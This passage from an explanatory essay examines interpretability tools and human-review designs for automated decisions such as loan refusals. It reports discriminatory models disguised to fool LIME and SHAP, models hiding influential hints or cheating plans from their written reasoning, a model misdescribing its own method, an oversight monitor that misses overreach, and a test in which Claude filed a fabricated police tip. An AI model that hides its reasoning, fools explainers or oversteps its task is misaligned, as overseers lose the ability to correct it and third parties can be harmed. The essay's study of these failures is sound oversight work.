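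The researchers used data on defendants, neighbourhoods and borrowers to build models that decided purely by race or sex. Once these models were disguised, LIME no longer ranked race as the most important input for any of the defendants tested, and SHAP no longer did so for most of them. The disguise worked less well on SHAP, partly because the credits SHAP assigns to inputs have to add up to the right total. Researchers are still working on countermeasures, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

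This is a problem for a court or regulator that relies on explanations from a company with something to hide, but much less so for a bank that only wants to understand its own model. Comparing real outcomes would immediately expose the crude models in this experiment, because a model that refuses people purely by race produces obvious racial gaps in approval rates. Milder discrimination would be harder to find that way and might also be easier to disguise.

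### Heat maps

For images, attribution is usually shown as a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected the output. Some methods measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these effects while gradually turning a blank image into the real one, so the map depends partly on what the developer treats as blank.

A heat map shows little more than a location. If it highlights the heart on a chest X-ray, a radiologist still doesn't know whether the model was responding to an enlarged heart, the heart's shape or the fluid around it. She may assume the model relied on the same feature she notices there.

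The maps can also be fragile. Slack and colleagues cite experiments in which tiny changes to an input greatly changed the explanation but not the model's prediction. In other work, researchers changed images in ways people couldn't see and got almost any heat map they wanted.

Heat maps are most useful when they highlight something that should be irrelevant. Hospitals sometimes print marks on their X-rays, and a model may learn that images with one hospital's mark tend to come from sicker patients. If the map highlights the mark, a developer can cover it and run the model on the image again. She should do this even if the map doesn't highlight the mark, because the results of Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that she shouldn't conclude much from a missing highlight.

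### A language model's written reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a SHAP chart, this text is part of the computation. The model processes what it has already written as it continues, so early steps can affect the answer. But the text is not guaranteed to include everything that affected the answer.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They then looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, which is good evidence that the hint influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so anyone reading the reasoning to learn why the model chose its answer would usually have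 been misled.

People are not obviously better at this, since few of the analysts in Anthropic's later trial mentioned the agent that had influenced them. But a bank that asks an officer for her reasons can also question her colleagues and look at her notes, while with a language model it may have only the text it produces.

The result is limited because both models are now old and a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. When a task is too hard to do without written steps, a model has more difficulty leaving out the important ones. The research organisation METR found in 2025 that models nearly always mentioned a hint when they needed complicated reasoning to use it. This suggests that written reasoning is a better guide to long calculations than to quick preferences, such as a slight bias against an applicant's address.

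Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less informative by accident. In another experiment from 2025, researchers at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but wrote about it less. A company that trains its model to produce reasoning that reads well to reviewers could get a similar result.

A loan officer can therefore use an agent's written reasoning to find problems, but not to rule them out. If the agent writes that it marked an applicant down for his neighbourhood, she has found a problem, but the neighbourhood may have counted against him even if the agent writes only about his income. To check, the bank could change the address on the file and see whether the agent reaches the same recommendation.

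### Studying the model's internal workings

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a network performs. Individual units are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. So researchers often train a second network to break down the first network's activity into a large number of patterns, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They can then test whether a concept affects the output by suppressing it or swapping it for another.

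In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team traced the internal steps a small Claude model took to reach its answers. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated the concept of Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced that concept with California, it answered "Sacramento". In another case, the model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers could tell that this plausible explanation was wrong because they had traced the model's internal steps.

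The team reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only part of the computation. Understanding how the model processed a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, and an applicant's file might run to 40 pages.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that one popular way of finding concepts did worse than a much simpler method at recognising harmful requests, and the team cut back its work on the technique. That same year, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. Meeting this goal would help a bank decide whether to use a model, but because it concerns faults in the model as a whole, it would not necessarily give each refused applicant a reason.

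### Whether explanations help reviewers

An accurate explanation could still fail to help the person reading it. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested heat maps with 457 American hospital clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure. Some of the AI's advice came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased model highlighted parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the diagnosis.

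| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Normal AI | 2.9 points higher |
| Normal AI with heat maps | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased AI | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased AI with heat maps | 9.1 points lower |

The heat maps gave clinicians a fair chance to notice that something was wrong, but clinicians who saw them did only slightly better with the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased in this way, so training might have helped. The cases were also online exercises, and heat maps are a crude form of explanation. However, in the apartment experiments, people who saw a readable model's formula were no better at correcting its mistakes, so the crudeness of heat maps probably does not fully explain the result.

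A useful explanation makes a reviewer more willing to accept right outputs and less willing to accept wrong ones. If an explanation only makes her more trusting, its effect depends on how well she reviewed without it. With the model that gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the right outputs leaves 39.5 errors on average. If a persuasive explanation halves both rates, she leaves about 45. A reviewer who also catches 40% of the errors but wrongly changes 3% of the right outputs goes from 58.5 errors to about 54. The same explanation makes the better reviewer worse and the weaker one slightly better, so a trial that averaged their results might find no effect.

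Telling people how accurate a model is does not solve this either. Buijsman describes an experiment in which participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those whose AI was 85% accurate did worse, spent less time and clicked less than those whose AI was 75% accurate. Anything that makes a model look more dependable, including a neat explanation, could plausibly reduce effort in the same way, although this study did not test explanations.

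Buijsman concludes that the explanations now available usually fall short of what people want from them, including helping reviewers rely on a model the right amount. I think this is fair of explanations that a reviewer can only read, but those she can check may do better. She can check "The employer's name is spelled differently on two payslips" by looking at the payslips, whereas "document quality: −14" gives her nothing to look at.

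### Why developers get more from imperfect tools

Developers can make good use of a tool that is often wrong, because they have time to test its results. Suppose an attribution tool flags ten possible faults in a bank's network, only one of which is real, and each takes an hour to investigate. Checking all ten takes ten hours, which is worthwhile if the network is going to score 100,000 people. A loan officer with 96 seconds per file doesn't have time to check even one.

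Developers can also look at many cases together. A single chart that attributes part of a poor score to the applicant's phone number might reflect a sampling error. If the same pattern appears in 3,000 files, developers should check whether the model has learned to treat area codes as a sign of risk. They can test this by changing the area codes, running the files again and comparing the scores.

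Interpretability tools are better at diagnosing a known fault than at finding an unknown one. Buijsman mentions a Tesla that slowed down on the motorway because its software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. A heat map of that scene might well have shown the model responding to the moon, but someone first had to encounter the problem or think to test for it. Buijsman says that people generally discover such mistakes only through extensive testing. The tools may therefore be most useful in a testing programme that already turns up many odd failures.

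### A phone contract for €10 a month

Unlike the reviewer or the developer, a refused applicant doesn't need to understand the model in general, and he often knows more about his own life than the bank does. The leading European ruling on what he can demand is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated credit assessment, had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, it gave her a score and said that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The score indicated that her credit was very good, so the explanation apparently didn't describe the assessment that had led to the refusal.

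The court held that the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse it from this duty. It also cannot just send her an algorithm or a description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, telling her how far different data would have led to a different result.

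An expert appointed by the Austrian court would have required much more: the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. The explanation the CJEU requires is easier to understand but gives her less to check. A regulator or court can partly make up for this by checking the information itself. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

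The words "actually applied" create a difficulty for banks with opaque models. LIME's weighted sum is an approximation that someone produced afterwards, not a procedure that the bank applied to anyone. A SHAP chart has the further problem that the analyst's choice of method can change which inputs appear in it. A safer answer would list the data the model used and add a counterfactual that the bank has confirmed by running the real model, because the counterfactual at least describes the model that made the decision. This is an interpretation of the judgment, which does not itself rank explanation methods.

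### Article 86 and decisions that a person makes

The ruling concerns automated decisions. An applicant whose score went to a loan officer may fall outside it, unless the officer relied on the score so heavily that the score itself counts as the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act narrows this gap. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right arises when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it covers an officer who used the system's advice. The system must be on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes credit scoring, though the article excludes critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

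The deployer then has to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but does not expressly have to explain why the model produced its output. An officer who refused an applicant because his payslips didn't match could meet much of this requirement without any interpretability tool. She may find it harder to describe the system's role, because she may not know how much the score influenced her.

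Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR comes first for automated decisions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page, most of the Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so the right will probably apply to few systems before then.

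The European consumer campaign group BEUC wants official guidelines to strengthen the right to explanation. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should contain enough for people to recognise a breach of the law, such as missing human oversight, and complain to the authorities. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse to explain. A bank could reasonably reply that applicants who get a full account of data quality, validation and oversight with every refusal may never find the information they need.

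The best defence of imperfect interpretability tools is that the people affected may need only a simple explanation. A loan applicant whose previous bank wrongly recorded a missed payment doesn't need to know how the model's 30,100 weights produced his score. If the bank tells him it would have approved the loan without the missed payment, he knows which letter to look for to prove the error. The same explanation would be little help to someone whose file is correct but whom the model has misjudged, because he has no false entry to point to. He would need a person with the authority to reconsider his case.

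## Ways for a person to step in before an automated action takes effect

Whether a loan officer gets a real chance to stop a wrong refusal before the letter goes out depends on how the bank has designed the process. Four questions bring out most of the differences between designs:

- What happens if nobody responds?
- How long does the person have?
- What can she see besides the model's own account of the case?
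- Can anyone undo the action afterwards?

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses similar criteria for AI models that write, defend and test software, and also asks whether an attacker might be trying to exploit the system. This matters for banks too, because a fraudster who learns that a bank reviews only loans above $10,000 can avoid review by asking for $9,900.

### Approval gates and veto windows

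An approval gate holds an action until a person approves it. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, build such gates into software run by AI agents, as checkpoints where the program pauses for permission or more information. Their design enforces an agent's limits from outside the agent, so the limits don't depend on the agent following them. At the bank, the mail software would block a letter until the officer approved it, whatever the model produced. Telling the model to "ask before sending" would not create a gate, because the letter would still go out if the model didn't ask.

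The drawback of a gate is that it delays decisions. If 300 refusals arrive each day and the officer can review only 200 properly, 1,000 applicants are waiting after ten working days. A veto window with the same staff produces no backlog, because 100 letters go out unread every day. Managers will probably notice a backlog but not the unread letters, so a bank that uses a veto window should count them. Under the UK regulator's draft criteria, the refusals sent unread would have no meaningful human involvement.

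The window must also be long enough for evidence to arrive. If the applicant's previous bank takes two days to confirm that a missed payment was its own mistake, and the window closes at five o'clock that day, the officer won't get the one fact that would change the decision in time. The officer therefore needs to be able to put a letter on hold as well as stop it.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

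According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot computer classified the descending Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They got no reply from the aircraft's identification system, and their own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

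The Tornado crew died even though a person had to order the launch. Requiring a person's approval offers little protection when she has one minute to decide, no independent evidence, and reason to believe that a missile is heading towards her.

The F/A-18 case is closer to a failed veto window. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready while the system was in automatic mode, and once ready, they fired without a separate order. To stop an action, people have to know that it will happen by default.

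A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very low error rate could be deadly.

More time to step in would not have been safe against a real missile. Commanders had better opportunities earlier, when they could have narrowed the range of flight paths that the computer treated as missiles, or kept automatic fire off while they expected few attacks.

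### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Most organisations have more time to review a decision than a Patriot missile crew does, but too few reviewers to check every one. They can use deferral, in which the system decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person. Engineers have studied rules for doing this since the 1950s, when C. K. Chow worked out which printed characters a reading machine should reject because it could not identify them reliably.

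A simple version sends a case to a person when:

(1 − p)L > r + hL

Here p is the model's confidence that its output is right, L is the cost of an error, r is the cost of a review, and h is the reviewer's error rate. The left side is the expected cost of letting the model decide, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes.

Suppose an error costs $1,000, a review costs $20, and the officer gets 5% of cases wrong. Sending her a case then costs $20 + $50 = $70 on average. Letting the model decide costs more than that on average when its chance of error exceeds 7%, so the bank should send her the cases in which the model's confidence is below 93%.

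| Model's confidence | Expected cost if the model decides | Expected cost if the officer decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $150 | $70 | Officer |
| 93% | $70 | $70 | Equal |
| 99% | $10 | $70 | Model |

The officer's error rate has to be measured on the kind of case she will receive. Her 5% may be an average over all files, but the model sends her the difficult ones. If she gets 15% of those wrong, a review costs $170 on average and the threshold falls to 83%. If the bank kept the threshold at 93%, it would be paying for worse decisions whenever the model's confidence was between 85% and 93%.

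The threshold for refusals also depends on whose losses the bank counts. Wrongly refusing a good borrower might cost the bank $300 in lost profit, which gives a threshold of about 88%. If the bank also counts $2,000 of harm to the applicant, L rises to $2,300 and the threshold to about 94%. The bank must choose which losses to include in the formula, although the threshold can look like a purely technical setting.

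### When the model is confident and wrong

The rule depends on p being accurate. Suppose a model reports 98% confidence for 1,000 self-employed applicants but is right about only 80% of them, because its training data included few people with irregular incomes. Under the rule, the expected cost of letting the model decide is $20 per case, less than the $70 for review, so no case goes to the officer. The real cost is $200 per case, and the bank loses $130,000 compared with reviewing them all.

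A reviewer would be most useful for these errors, but the rule keeps her from seeing them. Overconfidence is also common. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks often gave confidence figures higher than their accuracy justified. Rescaling the figures on test data largely corrected this, but the correction may fail for people unlike those in the test data.

The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases to a person. Many cannot detect when a case is beyond their limits, and even one that detects high uncertainty needs an explicit mechanism for passing control. The EDPS cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and a system cannot report uncertainty about an obstacle it has not detected.

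A bank can partly solve this by also sending cases to a person for reasons that do not depend on the model's confidence. The EDPS gives the example of a benefits claim in which income records conflict with the claimant's declared income. Ordinary software can detect that conflict and alert a person.

The bank should also send the officer a random sample of confident cases. If the model is right about 98% of them, she should find around six errors in 300 files. Finding 60 would show that the threshold is useless for these applicants. The sample has to include enough people from small groups.

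### Routing by risk in Swedish breast screening

In the best trial of routing cases to different amounts of review, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The radiologists with AI support did 44% less reading and found more breast cancers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

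The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth received each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The system also flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists had instructions to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together.

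The AI determined how much human review each mammogram received, but it never cleared a woman by itself. When the software failed to analyse 342 mammograms, those women got standard care, which meant more human review.

Radiologists in the trial saw the AI's risk score from the start, but its marks showing suspicious areas stayed hidden until the radiologists had finished their own reading. They could therefore search the whole image before the marks drew their attention to particular areas. The trial did not test whether hiding the marks helped.

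*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
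| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was the researchers' aim. The trial therefore shows that less reading did not make interval cancers much more common, but it does not show that AI reduced them.

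AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but led to only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives later, or it may have led some women to have treatment they never needed. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

The result also reflects the combined effect of risk scores, marks and varying the number of readers, so it does not show how much the routing contributed. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms. A clinic with less experienced staff might do worse, especially on mammograms that only one person reads.

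### Independent readings and a third opinion

Standard double reading is a way to catch errors. In Germany's programme, two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. At a bank using the same method, the officer and the model would each judge an application without seeing the other's answer, and a senior officer would settle disagreements.

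Independent readings differ from asking a reviewer to think first and then showing her the model's answer. In the heart-sound experiment, many participants reached the right answer and then gave it up. When readings are independent, the first answer stands, and a disagreement automatically goes to a third person. The method also suits opaque models, because the third person can examine the X-ray or the payslips without working out the model's reasoning.

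In 257,671 Danish screening mammograms, the first reader alone detected 63.7% of cancers, and two readers with arbitration detected 73.9%, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. If the second reader had detected the same share and missed cancers independently of the first, at least one of the two would have flagged 87% (1 − 0.363²). The actual gain was smaller, perhaps because some cancers are hard for any reader to see and because arbitration can dismiss a correct suspicion.

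One radiologist working with an AI can do about as well as two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (margin of error 0% to 9%). The study also tested AI as a third reader. Neither radiologist saw the AI's result, but a high AI score sent the case to the consensus conference even if both had cleared it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading did better than ordinary double reading.

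Ghanem explains why two checks can be weaker than they look. Let b(x) be the chance that a model makes an error on case x, and t(x) the chance that a checker misses that error. The share of cases in which an error gets past both is:

E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E[b] and E[t] are the averages over all cases. The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for the model also tend to be hard for the checker.

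Suppose half of a bank's applications are easy and half are hard. The model gets 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones wrong, an average of 10%. The checker would miss 5% of the errors in easy cases and 35% in hard ones, an average of 20%. Errors would go uncaught in 3.2% of applications, rather than the 2% found by multiplying the averages, because most of the model's errors occur in hard cases, where the checker misses more.

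Ghanem argues that two AI models trained on similar data are especially likely to share blind spots, even if they come from different companies. A person can share them too if she reads the model's verdict before forming her own view.

### Two-person approval

Two-person approval requires two people to agree before an action goes ahead. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential version, in which one person checks the other's decision, from a parallel version, in which neither knows the other's answer. The sequential version is easier to organise, but the second person may assume the first has already done the checking.

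When two people review an action, the rule for settling disagreements affects how many errors they stop. Suppose two officers each catch 40% of a model's wrong refusals, wrongly block 3% of its right ones, and make their mistakes independently. If either officer can stop a refusal, together they catch 64% of the wrong refusals and block about 6% of the right ones. If both must agree to stop it, they catch only 16% and block about 0.1%. An organisation should let either person stop the action when taking a wrong action is much worse than blocking a right one, as with an arrest based on a facial match.

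Two officers looking at the same screen still have only one source of evidence. If the model's summary omits a witness, both may approve it in good faith. It would be better for one of them to read the original statements.

### Automatic approvals and human refusals

A bank can let the model approve loans by itself but require an officer for every refusal. Most applicants then get a quick answer, and officers spend their time on the applicants whom a mistake would hurt. California has applied this idea to health insurance since January 2025. Insurers there may use AI to help review requests for treatment, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional can refuse one as medically unnecessary.

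Requiring a person to approve automated refusals works only if that person studies them. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Its software compared tests with a list of accepted diagnoses, so complexity does not explain the short reported review times.

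The officer's queue can also bias her. If she sees only applications that the model recommends refusing, she knows its recommendation before she opens the file. The bank could mix in some applications that the model would approve, without labelling them, so that she can infer less from a file's presence in the queue.

Whether automatic approval is safe depends on whom a wrong approval would harm. A wrongly approved loan can leave a borrower with debts they can't repay. DERM, the skin cancer system, discharges patients automatically and sends suspected cancers to a dermatologist, although a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary appointment. Its developer therefore needs much stronger evidence of safety than a bank that automates small loans.

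### Delay and undo

An organisation can also delay an automated action or make it easy to reverse. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives staff time to reach the customer, who may have information the fraud model lacks. The delay also inconveniences honest customers, such as someone who must pay for a house that day.

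Reversible actions need less review beforehand. An AI agent can edit a copy of a company's files instead of the originals, or move files to a holding folder for 30 days before deleting them. If something goes wrong, a person can restore the earlier version.

An automated action can be reversed only if someone notices the mistake while it can still be undone. Some actions that look reversible also cause lasting damage. A bank can withdraw a refusal letter and approve the loan, but by then someone else may have bought the house the applicant wanted.

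### Permission prompts for AI agents

Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, commonly use approval gates. Before an agent runs a command or changes a file, the user sees a prompt and can allow the action, refuse it, or allow all actions of that kind. If the user does nothing, the agent waits.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of these prompts. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests may be harmless. But someone who has approved 50 safe requests in a row may barely read the next one, a problem called approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it affects a user who is trying to finish her own task while supervising the agent. They cite research in which experienced developers saved effort by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and by assuming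 that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Many users eventually turn off most of the prompts. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each step (management by consent) to watching and stepping in (management by exception). The data do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

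Fewer approval prompts may be safer if they concern the actions that matter. In the same research, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A company that required approval only for those would interrupt its staff about eight times per 1,000 actions. It would still need a reliable way to recognise them, because a harmless-looking command can delete a folder.

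Another solution is to confine the agent so that few of its actions need approval. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that restricting the files and websites Claude Code could reach cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. If a programmer would otherwise get 200 prompts a day and spend 15 seconds on each, this would reduce daily checking from 50 minutes to eight.

Anthropic has also used a second model to decide which actions to block. In Anthropic's March 2026 figures, that model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Such a model is a useful filter when there would otherwise be no check, but a poor substitute for a careful person when an action could do serious harm.

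If an approval prompt shows only the agent's description of its next step, such as "send the standard letter", the user can't tell from the prompt whether that description is accurate. A better prompt would show the recipient and the full text, taken from the mail software that is about to send the letter.

### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled out its tip form, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

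Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Claude wrote in the tip that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

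Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip, which their system had marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

The harm was small because a spam filter unrelated to Anthropic's test stopped the tip. If the tip had reached a detective, she might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or questioned an innocent person. Anthropic could have withdrawn the tip once it knew about it, but for ten weeks neither the company nor the police knew there was anything to withdraw.

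An approval gate on the form's submit button would have let someone stop the tip, but a person approving thousands of test actions would soon have tired of it. Running the tests on offline copies of websites, or blocking all form submissions, would have prevented the tip without relying on anyone's attention. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. Daily log checks could have cut the delay in discovering the tip to a day, but would not have prevented it.

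*VITAL*, a framework for testing AI agents in drug development (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), suggests rating an agent's risk by what it could plausibly do if its controls failed, as well as by what its instructions permit. By that standard, an agent with access to live websites and their forms was risky even though its task was to produce harmless examples.

### Testing a review step with planted errors

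Burugupalli and colleagues treat human review as a control that needs testing, not as a reason to rate a system's underlying risk lower. An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they catch, as airports do by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of bags.

Experiments on visual search show why airports need such tests. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. A later study found that newly trained American airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare.

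Planted errors may improve vigilance as well as measure it. Wolfe's team reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice, with frequent targets and immediate feedback, helped people find rare targets afterwards. But this effect also complicates the measurement. If a bank's model is wrong in 1% of cases and the bank plants errors in another 4%, its officers see five times as many errors as before, so their measured performance applies only while the planting continues.

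An airport can be unsafe even if its screeners do well on planted images. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled fake weapons or explosives past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although the agency in charge was already using planted images. The undercover tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers, so the failures were not all at the X-ray machine. Likewise, a bank that tests how well its officers spot wrong scores should also check that the mail software stops a letter when an officer objects.

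A test at the bank could work like this:

1. The bank takes closed files whose right answers it knows, and changes some of the scores to wrong ones.
2. It adds these files to the officers' normal queue at unpredictable times, along with some unchanged files, which measure the false override rate.
3. The software removes each test file once the officer has responded, so that no letter goes out.
4. The officer learns straight away whether she was right.

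If officers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the bank can estimate their catch rate at 60%, give or take about ten percentage points. If they also corrected 30 real errors that month, there were probably about 50 in total (30 ÷ 0.6), of which about 20 got through.

That estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Ghanem's test of independence compares how often a checker misses a model's own errors and errors planted without the model's help. Suppose a second team rechecks a sample of files in depth and finds that officers miss 64% of the model's own errors and 40% of planted ones, a ratio of 1.6. The 30 corrections then imply about 83 real errors, of which officers missed 53. A bank that relied on planted errors alone would have greatly overestimated how well its review worked.

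### Choosing a design

The table is a starting point for choosing a design. Its last row covers decisions that leave no time for a person to step in, so people have to set the limits in advance.

| Design | Stakes | Speed | Reversibility | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | High | The action can wait | Hard to undo | An agent wants to email a customer |
| Two-person approval | Very high | The action can wait | Impossible to undo fully | Police want to arrest someone after a facial match |
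| Independent readings with a third opinion | High | Hours or days | A missed case is hard to put right | Radiologists screen for cancer |
| Deferral or routing by risk | Mixed, with too many cases to review fully | Most cases need a quick answer | Errors in unreviewed cases must be tolerable or correctable | A bank sorts thousands of small loan applications |
| Automatic approval, human refusal | A wrong refusal is much worse than a wrong approval | Approvals are quick and refusals can wait | Wrong approvals are cheap or correctable | An insurer reviews requests for treatment |
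| Veto window | Moderate | There is time to check before the deadline | Partly reversible | A company schedules a routine payment |
| Delay or undo | Low to moderate | The action starts at once or after a short wait | Easy to undo | An agent edits a copy of a file |
| Limits set in advance | High | Seconds | Impossible to undo | A battery defends itself against missiles |
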